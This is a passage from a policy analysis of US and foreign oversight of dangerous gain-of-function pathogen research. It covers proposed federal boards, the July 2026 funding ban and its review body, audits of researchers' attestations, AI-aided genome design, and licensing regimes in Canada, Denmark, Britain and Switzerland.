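The decision applied only to the FTC, and the majority declined to define the limits of executive power. On the same day, the court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look vulnerable.

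Defenders of a pathogen board could argue that it would give orders to government agencies, not to private citizens. I doubt this would be enough.

 The board would write regulations, decide who may receive federal money and overrule the president's own department heads.

Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, a law firm's note on the ruling, suggests that boards limited to investigating and reporting can probably keep their protection against removal. If so, Congress can create a pathogen reviewer whose decisions are binding or one whom the president can't fire, but probably not one with both advantages. Binding power seems more valuable, because an adviser with a secure job could say publicly that an approval was a mistake but couldn't stop the experiment.

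Congress has other ways to limit a president's control, and the Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum, requiring more than a simple majority, and giving the Senate a say over appointments. S. 854 makes little use of them. It sets no quorum, the first members' terms would all end at about the same time, and it clearly requires Senate confirmation only for the executive director. A president could apparently dismiss the other eight members and choose their replacements alone. Appointing them without the Senate may be a constitutional problem, because senior officials who answer only to the president normally need its consent.

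A president who opposed the research could also leave the seats empty. Since agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval, an empty board would amount to a ban on most of it. An agency could still temporarily fund any project that it could plausibly connect to a public health emergency or a national security concern, once 15 days had passed without an answer from the board.

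### Two designs for a national agency

S. 854 would add a reviewer to the existing system, while Gillum and colleagues propose replacing much of that system with a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. The agency would take over the select agent program, permits to import microbes, rules for shipping them and the oversight of laboratory animals, which are now divided among several departments. It would also review dual-use research, set binding standards for high-containment laboratories, list those laboratories in a national register and inspect them. Its authority would cover private and classified research. Whistleblowers could make complaints through a hotline.

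The agency would not do or fund high-risk research. Its grants would pay for biosafety studies that use less hazardous substitutes for dangerous microbes. This would keep it separate from the funders of that research, but the proposal does not settle who would lead the agency or how a president could remove that person.

Gillum and colleagues admit that Washington has a strong bias against creating new agencies, and that the one they propose would need new laws and new money. They also warn that if Congress waits for a serious accident, it may legislate hastily and badly. That is a good reason to work out the details now, even if the agency has little chance of approval soon.

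The Bioresponsibility Authority that Snyder and colleagues propose would also regulate research regardless of who funds it, and would report directly to the president. A panel inside the authority would review all research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, including those that threaten only animals or plants. Laboratories could appeal regulatory decisions to a board that includes outside experts. The authority could suspend its rules for research needed during an outbreak.

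Institutions would still review most other dual-use research. Snyder and colleagues would give universities the role in these reviews that the 2024 policy assigned to funding agencies, unless a university asked the authority to review the research instead. The authority would receive the results and could comment on them, but could overrule the university only in extreme circumstances. Universities would therefore gain control over their own projects in this category.

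The division is sensible because an agency that examined every dual-use project would have less time for the few that might start a pandemic. But the division would leave universities to look for most information hazards in their own research. Regular checks on a sample of the universities' decisions would be an inexpensive improvement.

Both proposals also link regulation to promotion, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, though more weakly. Gillum and colleagues expect their agency to help the biotechnology industry by simplifying its rules. Snyder and colleagues insist on separation from any body that promotes the life sciences, yet introduce their own authority as a way "to promote the nation's continued preeminence in global life science research". These aims probably help to win support, and clear rules can make research both safer and easier. But a regulator will find it harder to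 refuse an industry's projects if Congress judges it by that industry's success.

| Test | Board under S. 854 | National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Bioresponsibility Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the funder | Yes | Yes | Yes, though NIH and CDC would keep updating the main safety manuals |
| Free of personal stake | Partly: members could keep outside jobs, subject to conflict checks | The agency would not fund risky research, but rules for individual reviewers are unsettled | Yes in structure for the riskiest research; universities would review most of the rest |
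| Able to bind | Yes, but only for federal funding | Yes, for public and private research | Yes for the riskiest research, rarely for other dual-use projects |
| Protected from political removal | On paper, but probably not after *Slaughter* | Unsettled | Unlikely, since it would exercise executive power and report to the president |
| Expert enough to judge | Six scientists, a biosafety expert and two security experts, with a small staff | Could draw on the staff of the programs it absorbed | Could do the same, with outside experts for appeals |

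Congress has taken only a small step toward either agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the government has repeatedly assigned new biological risks to whichever office was convenient, and that further piecemeal reform would continue the pattern. It supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a 2026 bill that would require the White House to plan how to consolidate oversight. The plan might include a new agency but wouldn't have to. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

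### Whether enough independent experts exist

Any new reviewer would face a shortage of experts with no ties to the applicants. Even the reformers are a small group. Gerald Epstein reviewed Gillum's article for the journal that published it. Three months later, he and his colleagues published the competing proposal for a Bioresponsibility Authority.

The small number of cases makes review easier. Snyder and colleagues cite a survey in which 53 of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. That probably overstates the amount of research, because some respondents worked at the same institution and others may have misunderstood the term. Even if 50 institutions each started one such project a year, which Snyder and colleagues consider a very cautious assumption, the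 total would be less than 0.1% of NIH's awards. One panel could handle them all by reviewing about one project a week.

Not every voting member needs experience altering flu viruses. A pathogen board could question virologists as courts question expert witnesses, without letting them decide the outcome. Immunologists, epidemiologists and retired virologists could do much of the judging. S. 854 would let the board appoint an advisory panel of outside scientists. The bill requires board members, but not panel members, to be American citizens, so the board could consult virologists abroad, who are less likely to depend on NIH.

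The bill would bar panel members from advising on anything in which they have an "identified or perceived conflict of interest". The field is so small that a strict reading could exclude nearly everyone who has worked with the virus. It would be better to let people with conflicts testify, with their ties disclosed publicly, but not vote.

Some disagreements would remain. NSABB's members questioned Fouchier and still couldn't agree on what he had made. When the applicant is the only scientist who has worked with a strain, a board can accept the applicant's prediction, pay another laboratory to test part of it safely, or require precautions that would be adequate if the prediction were wrong.

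### Whether presidential appointment would politicize review

Politics already affects these decisions. The president appoints the health secretary and the NIH director and can dismiss either. In April 2020 NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant for a reason federal rules do not allow. If a board's decisions appeared in a public report, such interference would at least be easier to notice.

A single national agency could be more exposed to political pressure than the present system. To loosen or tighten control over pathogen research, a president now has to work through NIH, CDC, the Agriculture Department and several others. If one agency did all their regulatory work, a new director could change course much faster. Sidley expects federal enforcement to follow the White House's priorities more closely after *Slaughter*, so laboratories might face different rules under each administration.

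Protecting the board from the president would not have kept politics out either. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that independent agencies often become more obedient to Congress instead. S. 854 would give Paul's committee, which voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt, access to all the board's records. The committee's leaders would also recommend candidates for the board.

The proposal by Snyder and colleagues, published before the ruling, contains a partial remedy. They want a separate National Bioresponsibility Incident Board to collect confidential reports, investigate accidents when asked and recommend changes, without punishing anyone. If Sidley is right about boards that only investigate and report, Congress could probably protect this board's members from dismissal by the president, who could still replace the people who approve experiments.

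## The US funding ban of July 2026 and its review body

While Congress considered a new board, the White House used its existing power to decide what federal agencies fund. Its policy of July 20, 2026 forbids them to fund any dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It also creates an independent third-party review body (ITPRB) to assess projects that might belong in that category.

A reviewer judges whether the benefits of one experiment justify its risks, while a ban settles that question once for a whole class of experiments. A ban is attractive when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 40 million and most of the people able to make them have a stake in the answer. The drawback is that it rules out even an unusually valuable experiment in the class without individual review. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy partly by saying that there are "categories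 of research too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Somebody still has to decide whether an experiment falls under the funding ban. This is easy for mirror bacteria, but for altered viruses the argument is now about whether a project meets the definition, rather than whether it is worth the risk. Applicants also have more to lose than they did under P3CO, when admitting that a project might create a pandemic pathogen led to delay and extra conditions. Admitting that a project is DGOF research now means losing the federal money for it.

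### From the executive order to the policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace that policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order defined DGOF research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and added a list of outcomes similar to those in earlier rules on dual-use research. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of such work in countries of concern, but only a suspension in the United States.

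An earlier draft had reportedly banned domestic funding outright, and some critics of the research were disappointed, according to Britschgi's (2025) article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research two days after the order. In a June notice that the University of Maine quoted, NIH told researchers to search their existing grants by June 30 for any work that met the definition. It suspended 40 projects in July.

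OSTP missed its deadline of September 2. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until that August, told Britschgi that the internal disputes were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The policy OSTP approved, more than ten months late, contains no procedure for waiving the ban. Agencies can request a review within 30 days for a project that is critical to national security or necessary in a declared emergency, if its potential benefits exceed its risks. A quick approval does not override other policies.

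In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. That seems fair, since the 2014 pause was temporary and much narrower.

### What the policy bans

Research meets the definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

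| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms | A flu strain that causes more severe disease |
| Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine | A virus that infects vaccinated people |
| Making the agent resist drugs or other countermeasures, or evade tests | A bacterium that survives the standard antibiotic |
| Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate | Bird flu that spreads between ferrets |
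| Changing which hosts or tissues it infects | An animal virus that becomes able to infect people |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it | A crop that loses its resistance to a fungus |
| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | A rebuilt copy of a vanished virus |

The harm condition mainly determines which research the definition covers, because the rest of the definition is so broad. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of agents or on pandemic potential. The U.S. government's new policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living organism, and even those that spoil food or materials. Read literally, this includes viruses that kill bacteria. Doctors who try to make such a virus attack more kinds of drug-resistant bacteria are trying to change its host range, and vaccine makers do the same to flu strains when they adapt them to hens' eggs. Neither project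 is likely to cause the kind of harm the policy describes, such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

An information hazard can also satisfy the harm condition, so an experiment might qualify because of what an attacker would learn from its publication, even if the laboratory never had an accident.

Research is potential DGOF research if it "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could cause the same scale of harm. Agencies may fund it after the ITPRB has reviewed it to make sure that it does not meet the full definition. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the outcome has to be. The policy counts an outcome as potential only if relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial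 risk".

This still improves on P3CO's "reasonably anticipated", because an experiment with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic virus should now at least reach the ITPRB. Its eligibility for federal funding would then depend on whether 30% is a substantial risk, and the policy gives no figure.

Fouchier's bird flu experiment would probably meet the definition, because it was designed to test whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. Bernard Moss's proposal to combine two strains of mpox would probably also meet it, since the policy does not require a pathogen to have pandemic potential. Boston University's hybrid would still be a hard case, because the policy does not specify which of its two parent strains to compare it with.

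### Whether the wording is too lax or too strict

Marc Lipsitch, who has asked for tighter controls for more than a decade, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply the policy.

A cautious university might treat any change in a microbe's host range or drug resistance as potential DGOF research, since almost any infectious disease could do serious harm if it spread far enough. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she believed the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should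 invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness. Infectious disease experts raised similar worries in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

The U.S. government says in its summary of the policy that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The policy also allows for essential medical products and defenses against biological weapons. But a university lawyer deciding whether to let a project proceed will probably give more weight to the definition and penalties than to the government's intentions.

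The lax reading comes from a footnote, which states that some research will contribute to vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. Supporters of the 2011 bird flu experiments claimed this kind of benefit for them. A reviewer who believed those supporters could conclude that a similar experiment today fell outside the definition, and therefore outside the ban. The footnote brings back much of the case-by-case weighing that a ban is supposed to remove.

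Scientists also complained that they could not tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. A short list of plainly forbidden experiments, such as making a dangerous bird flu spread between mammals, would have helped. The general definition could then have covered risks that nobody had thought to list. Without a list, researchers will have to rely on the agencies' guidance and on whatever the ITPRB reveals about its early decisions.

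### One proposal's route through the system

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants NIH to fund tests of a new antiviral drug against a bird flu strain found in cattle. The tests might produce a drug-resistant virus, even though the virologist isn't trying to create one.

The virologist first classifies the project and signs an attestation. The policy lists biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks for applicants to consider, but does not define "epistemic" risks. If the virologist attests that a dangerous resistant strain is highly unlikely, the proposal can go to NIH without a risk-benefit analysis. A university official must still certify under penalty of law that the application is truthful, and the university must confirm that the virologist classified the project correctly.

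If the virologist thinks a dangerous strain might emerge, the university's review committee helps prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis before the virologist applies for funding. If NIH then decides the science is worth funding, the virologist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. They might agree to use a weakened strain, restrict access to the laboratory, or alert a journal before submitting the paper.

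The plan must ensure that no DGOF research takes place. The drafting is confusing because, under the policy's definition, the plan is not a way to permit "DGOF or potential DGOF research", yet its purpose is to get a potential DGOF project approved.

NIH sends these documents to the ITPRB, and intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies can contribute what they know. The ITPRB should finish its review within 90 days of receiving the documents, where practicable. The virologist's total wait will be longer, but the schedule would still be quick compared with the two years or more that one team waited under P3CO.

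The ITPRB then makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. If NIH funds the project, the plan becomes a condition of the grant, the university's committee checks it at least once a year, and NIH must approve any changes. The virologist should stop work if the risk increases, even before the experiment might count as DGOF research.

If the rules are broken, the virologist or the university could lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences money for up to five years. Every grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This would make it easier to sue a university under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from those who knowingly obtain its money with false statements.

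The funding penalties can apply to researchers who fail to "recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research, as well as to those who lie. The policy lets officials be lenient, but an honest mistake could still end a laboratory's work. This risk gives researchers a good reason to watch for unexpected results. It may also lead them to declare harmless projects as risky, and a researcher who realizes a month late that an experiment went wrong will have a reason not to report it.

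### How independent the ITPRB is

The policy does not guarantee that the ITPRB will be as independent as its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and its members can include government officials. The ITPRB must confirm that members have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether a salary from NIH counts as one. Inglesby and Lipsitch thought that it should. If many members came from NIH, the ITPRB would not be independent of the funder.

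The ITPRB also can't bind anyone. The policy bars agencies from funding DGOF research but does not explain who prevails if the ITPRB thinks a project meets the definition and the agency disagrees. The policy's funding penalties apply to researchers and institutions, not to agency officials who ignore the ITPRB's advice. Under P3CO, NIAID followed its reviewers' advice or went beyond it, so the ITPRB's lack of binding authority may matter less than it seems.

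The range of expertise that the policy requires should be a strength of the ITPRB. Its members must cover more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy doesn't set the number of members or require a majority of scientists. Because the ITPRB will consider threats to crops and livestock as well as people, even a large panel will often need outside specialists who know the particular microbe.

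The clearest improvement is openness. Unlike the P3CO panel, the ITPRB must provide its members' names. The policy doesn't specify who will receive them, but the U.S. government's summary describes the body as "public-facing". The ITPRB must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. The agencies' own annual reports on the reviewed projects go to White House offices, with no requirement to publish them, so outsiders might learn what the ITPRB recommended but not whether the agency followed the recommendation.

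The ITPRB would have a wider reach than the P3CO panel, which reviewed projects only for HHS. It serves every federal agency that funds life sciences research and can also check some projects that nobody referred to it.

### Researchers still classify their own projects

That power to check matters because the people who want to do the research still make the first decision. Researchers and their institutions are initially responsible for identifying potential DGOF projects, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of American biology societies.

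The 2025 search of existing grants also depended on insiders, and almost none of the 40 projects NIH suspended involved viruses. Richard Ebright told Britschgi that NIH's program officers for virology had "simply nullified" the order by failing to report dozens of obvious cases. Ebright has campaigned against this research for years, and he was inferring the officers' motives from the list. NIH insisted it strongly supported the order. Still, the search was meant to find dangerous gain-of-function research and turned up hardly any virology, so it probably missed something, whether through resistance or confusion.

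Under the new policy, the ITPRB may each year audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their projects are not in a restricted category.

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose 100 projects really need the ITPRB's review, and researchers wrongly declare 20 of them safe. A 25% audit would include about five of those 20. If the auditors spot 80% of the errors they examine, they will catch four and miss one. With the 15 that they never examined, 16 projects remain undetected, or 16% of all those that needed review:

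20% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.80) = 16%

Even with perfect auditors, 15 would remain. The funding agency's own check should reduce the number further, but not by much if its staff rely on the same mistaken prediction as the researcher.

The audit would seriously deter researchers from lying, but not from being honestly too optimistic. On these figures, a researcher who knowingly files one false attestation has a 20% chance of being caught. One who files five has a 67% chance of being caught at least once, and could then lose federal funding for five years.

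The ITPRB will probably audit far fewer than 25% of negative attestations, which is the upper limit. If each of NIH's roughly 58,000 yearly awards involved one negative attestation, auditing a quarter of them would mean about 14,500 audits a year, or more than 50 every working day. Most would be of research that could not start an epidemic.

The policy mentions only random audits, which are a poor way to find a few dangerous projects among tens of thousands of harmless ones. The ITPRB could instead examine every negative attestation from the few laboratories that do the riskiest work, along with a small random sample from everyone else. It is also unclear whether agencies must send the ITPRB all negative attestations or only those for proposals they already suspect.

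### What was in place by December 2026

The policy set three main deadlines, counted from July 20.

| Deadline | What was due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | The ITPRB | The government does not appear to have announced the body or its members |
| November 17, 2026 | Guidance from funding agencies to research institutions | NIH does not appear to have issued any |
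| January 16, 2027 | University review committees, official contacts and researcher training | Not yet due |

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, included NIH notices issued as late as November 16. It still listed the DGOF policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The agencies may have done more than they have announced. They could also cite another passage in the policy, which gives departments 180 days to issue their guidance and would move the second deadline to January 16.

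The delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, because projects that NIH flagged as potential DGOF research can proceed only when both the guidance and the review body exist. The policy has already replaced P3CO, so no working federal panel can review new potential DGOF proposals. For now, federal money is unavailable for either DGOF or potential DGOF research, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

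OSTP can change all of this without Congress's approval. It must review the policy at least every four years, and a new administration could replace it sooner, as the present one did with the 2024 policy. But universities can't count on a change. In early December, they had about six weeks left to appoint their committees and start training researchers, apparently without NIH's guidance on how to tell which projects the ban covers.

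## Research that funding rules do not reach

Universities have to prepare for the July 2026 policy only because they want federal money. An agency can attach conditions to a grant, but the conditions bind only those who accept the money. The main penalty, losing federal funding for up to five years, would ruin most academic virologists' careers but wouldn't matter to a company that has never applied for a grant.

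The funding ban covers little privately funded research or research in other countries. It also exempts most purely computational work, even when the government funds it. Some countries have instead passed licensing laws that apply regardless of who funds the research.

### Private money

The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by American organizations would take "additional statutory action", meaning an act of Congress. Until then, a group of officials from several agencies is supposed to explore ways to manage the risks, including those of privately funded work.

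Two sets of federal rules apply to everyone, and the policy leaves both in place. The select agent rules cover anyone who holds a listed microbe, and export controls restrict sending certain microbes, equipment and technical information abroad. Neither was designed for judging whether an experiment is too dangerous to do. A company that takes no federal money generally needs no federal approval to alter a virus that is not a select agent, even if the change could make the virus much more contagious.

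Universities that receive federal life sciences funding must compare all their life sciences research with the DGOF definition, including projects with private sponsors. Once a year they must tell their main federal funder about any privately funded project that is, or might be, DGOF research. They don't have to stop the project, and the policy only "strongly encourage[s]" them to make plans for preventing such work. An experiment could also begin and end between two annual reports. An organization with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything, although ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applies for a grant.

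The gap is probably small at present. The best-known experiments of this kind had public funding, and a drug company has little commercial reason to make a pandemic virus. But the ban makes private money more attractive. A virologist who can no longer get an NIH grant for an experiment could ask a foundation to pay for it and do it in the same building.

### Research in other countries

The policy forbids federal agencies from funding life sciences research in "countries of concern", or research outside the United States by institutions and individuals of concern. It names none of them. Intelligence, health, agriculture and diplomatic officials had until November 17, 2026, to list them.

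This prohibition is much wider than the one on DGOF research. The policy defines life sciences research to include every branch of biology, so it rules out a study of wheat as well as a study of bat viruses. In other countries, the funding agency must make sure the laboratory meets American safety and security standards, but it can put more effort into checking riskier projects.

The best argument for cutting off funding is that the government can't supervise the research it pays for, as the missing Wuhan records showed. A funder that can't find out what happened in a laboratory probably can't enforce a safety condition there.

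Withdrawing funding weakens oversight, however, because the right to inspect usually comes with the grant. A funder can require progress reports and site visits, or make a laboratory stop if a virus grows faster than expected, but once the payments end, it can only ask. By EcoHealth's account, NIH requested the Wuhan institute's records only after ordering the payments to stop, when the institute had little reason to cooperate.

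The amount of oversight the United States gives up by restricting foreign funding depends on the country. In China, U.S. oversight was weak even when NIH was paying for research. The loss would be greater in a country with cooperative scientists and poor facilities, where an American grant might pay for better equipment and inspections. The policy still allows funding there if the agency judges the oversight adequate, but an agency worried about criticism may find it easier to refuse.

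The ban does not stop the research in either case. Fouchier's laboratory is in the Netherlands, and the American government had a say in his bird flu experiment because NIH helped pay for it. If a European funder paid for a similar experiment today, the policy would not affect it. The United States "encourages global cessation" of DGOF research, but it cannot make a laboratory stop if the laboratory doesn't want its money.

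### Design on a computer

Biologists can now use AI to design genetic sequences. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, announced that they had made working viruses whose complete genomes an AI model had generated. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. As a sensible but voluntary precaution, the model's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of its training data.

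The same abilities are useful in medicine. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the country's defenses against biological threats, credits a team at the University of Cambridge with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team intends it to protect against a whole family of viruses, provisionally the coronaviruses, including mutated versions. A ban on designing viral components by computer would make this kind of work harder.

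The American policy generally does not restrict design work done on a computer. Researchers may use federal money to build models and design new forms of microbes, unless an entity of concern is involved. The DGOF rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed microbe and the result could meet the DGOF definition.

A sequence on a screen can't infect anyone, which is a good reason to draw the line there. But the line fits badly with the rest of the policy, which counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society. A detailed design for a more dangerous virus could be such a hazard. The ban might therefore cover a researcher who altered a real virus and published the results, but not one who published a design equally useful to an attacker.

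The policy does not require anyone to approve purely computational projects. The White House science office is to convene officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives them no power to stop anything. The most practical check may come later, when someone orders the DNA. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to mandate screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, Nextgov reported. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies develop some of the most capable AI models. They warned that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach. Their proposal would place the legal duty on DNA sellers rather than AI developers.

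Britain has published screening guidance for both buyers and sellers. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, describes it as best practice on its page *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*. The British government thinks technology is changing faster than policy can adapt, leaving gaps in oversight. It expects more vaccine research to move to automated "cloud" laboratories, which customers can use remotely. An outside reviewer would then need to know who designed the experiment, who ordered it and where it took place.

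### Canada licenses the laboratory

Under a licensing law, work with a dangerous microbe is illegal until the government permits it, so a company can't escape the rule by paying for the research itself.

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) is one of the broadest such laws. It forbids anyone to knowingly possess, use, produce or store a human pathogen without a license from the health minister, with some exemptions. It covers risk groups 2 to 4, which run from microbes that seldom cause serious disease to those that are deadly, contagious and hard to treat. A microbe doesn't have to be on a list to be covered, and synthetic versions count. The Act also treats some genetic material as a pathogen, so a laboratory might need a license before it has a live virus. The licensing requirement took effect in December 2015.

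Licenses last up to five years for most work in risk group 2, three years for most in group 3 and one year for group 4. Inspectors appointed by the health minister can enter any place where they reasonably believe regulated work is going on, even if its owner never applied for a license, and need consent or a warrant only for a private home. They can copy documents, take samples and seize material. If a laboratory ignores an order to fix a problem, an inspector can have somebody else fix it.

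Laboratories also have some protection against a mistaken regulator. A license holder who objects to a suspension can ask for a review by three experts. The minister picks one, the license holder picks another, and those two choose the third. The minister must consider their report but makes the final decision.

A Canadian license mostly concerns the microbe and the laboratory. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), scientists who intend to make a pathogen more virulent, more contagious or more resistant to treatment must notify the license holder and the biological safety officer in writing. The license holder is usually their employer, and the safety officer may work there too. This rule does not require the scientists to tell the government. If the altered microbe would belong in a higher risk group than the license covers, the laboratory would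 presumably need a new authorization first.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* requires research institutions applying for a license to describe how they identify, assess and manage research that someone could misuse, including gain-of-function work. But the agency asks for only a "very high level" description and promises that the plan's quality and completeness won't delay a license. Its newest advice on the subject, *Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* (2026), is not binding.

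Canada's licensing rules cover privately funded research but leave most judgments about individual experiments to the institutions that do them. If Boston University had made its hybrid COVID-19 virus in Canada, it would have needed a license to work with the virus at all, and inspectors could have visited. But the university could still have decided for itself whether the hybrid was worth making.

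The Public Health Agency of Canada is not fully separate from the research it regulates. It administers the law and also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which works with the most dangerous viruses. The act covers government laboratories, which is better than exempting them, but it means the agency licenses its own scientists.

Outside opinions of the system differ. *A case study of regulation done well?*, an assessment posted on an internet forum, praises it as comprehensive and flexible, and its author is 75% confident in that judgment. The Logic's *Major gaps in Canada's rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned* reports that federal experts warned senior officials in a presentation that the law was based on the assumption that only the federal government would run top-security laboratories, although others were planning to. The regulators also lacked some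 of the expertise they needed, and inspections of lower-security laboratories might have to increase by half.

Parliament amended the act in March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) lists tougher security screening and a lower threshold for reporting dangerous incidents among the changes. License holders must now keep a list of everyone with remote access to a laboratory, which should help with automated facilities. A design that exists only on a computer still appears to fall outside the license requirement, because the law regulates physical material.

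### Denmark can license the experiment

Denmark has stricter rules in the area where Canada gives institutions the most discretion. According to Madsen's *Biosecurity in Denmark* (2021), companies, universities and hospital laboratories need a license before working with certain microbes, related equipment or "intangible technology", which includes knowledge that someone could use to make a biological weapon.

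A national biosecurity center founded in 2001 issues the licenses. *Efficient Practical Approach to Biosecurity* (2019), a handbook based on the center's experience, explains how it deals with dual-use research. Scientists first screen their own proposals and consult the center if they find a serious risk of misuse. The center can examine an experiment's design and purpose before it begins and set conditions on how the scientists do it. It might suggest a weaker virus, for example, or restrict the project to a few trusted people. It can also review finished results and set conditions for publishing them. If necessary, it can close the project, and offenders may face fines or prison.

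This is close to the early review that NSABB called for in 2012, whereas the Dutch government could intervene only when Fouchier wanted to send his manuscript abroad.

The weak point is again that the scientist has to notice the risk. The handbook's example is an Australian team that was trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice. The team accidentally made a version of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. After they published the work in 2001, readers worried that someone might apply the same idea to smallpox. Mousepox is harmless to people, so a laboratory that handles nothing more dangerous might never need a license or meet an inspector. The team's leaders later said nobody had been available to advise them about misuse, and the journal's reviewers had not raised the issue.

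Denmark tries to reduce this problem through teaching and regular contact. The center trains a biosecurity officer at each licensed facility, and the handbook suggests one caseworker for every 10 to 20 facilities. Inspectors ask about new projects as well as locks and inventories. On one visit, they found the key to a freezer of controlled microbes within easy reach of a thief. Madsen says most of the center's work is promoting good habits, even though it has legal authority.

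That closeness could make the center less willing to refuse a project. The handbook describes an ideal inspection as "a dialogue between equals", and the facility knows the date in advance. The center also belongs to Statens Serum Institut, a state institute that does its own infectious disease research. Still, the center doesn't fund the experiments it reviews, and it can stop them, whereas the P3CO panel could only advise.

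This is probably easier in a small country, where the center's staff can know nearly every relevant laboratory personally. An American equivalent would need many more caseworkers and a way to keep their decisions consistent.

### Britain and Switzerland concentrate on accidents

Britain regulates the risks of accidents and misuse separately. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Biology*, Vallance (2025), then a science minister, named two main laws that apply to gain-of-function research. One covers genetically modified organisms in laboratories, and the other, an antiterrorism law, protects dangerous microbes from theft and misuse.

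The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, enforces the first. A laboratory must assess the risks, take expert advice and notify HSE before it first uses a building for such work. The rules sort projects into four classes by the containment they need, whatever their purpose, and HSE must consent before the most hazardous projects begin. The government therefore reviews some individual experiments, but mainly to check whether the laboratory can contain the organism. Under the antiterrorism law, police can inspect how laboratories secure listed microbes.

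Neither law makes one body responsible for deciding whether an experiment's results would be too useful to an attacker. Britain leaves much of that decision to funders. UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* covers research that changes which hosts a pathogen infects or how severe a disease it causes. This leaves the same gap as in the United States, because a private sponsor doesn't have to follow UKRI's policy.

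Inspection has also been uneven. In 2008, HSE told a parliamentary committee that it expected to visit level 4 laboratories every year and level 3 laboratories every three years. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* recorded evidence that visits were often infrequent unless somebody had reported a problem. That evidence is old, but it illustrates that a legal power to inspect achieves little without enough inspectors.

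Switzerland has a similar system under its Containment Ordinance of 2012. Laboratories must notify the federal government of lower-risk work with pathogens and obtain a permit for the two highest risk classes. The cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, inspect the laboratories. As in Britain, the classes are based on the harm the organism itself could do to people and the environment, not on how a reader might use the published results.

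| Country | What needs permission or notice | Who inspects | Who judges the risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Most work with human pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 | Inspectors appointed by the health minister | Mostly the research institution |
| Denmark | Listed microbes, related equipment and sensitive knowledge | The national biosecurity center | The scientist first, then the center |
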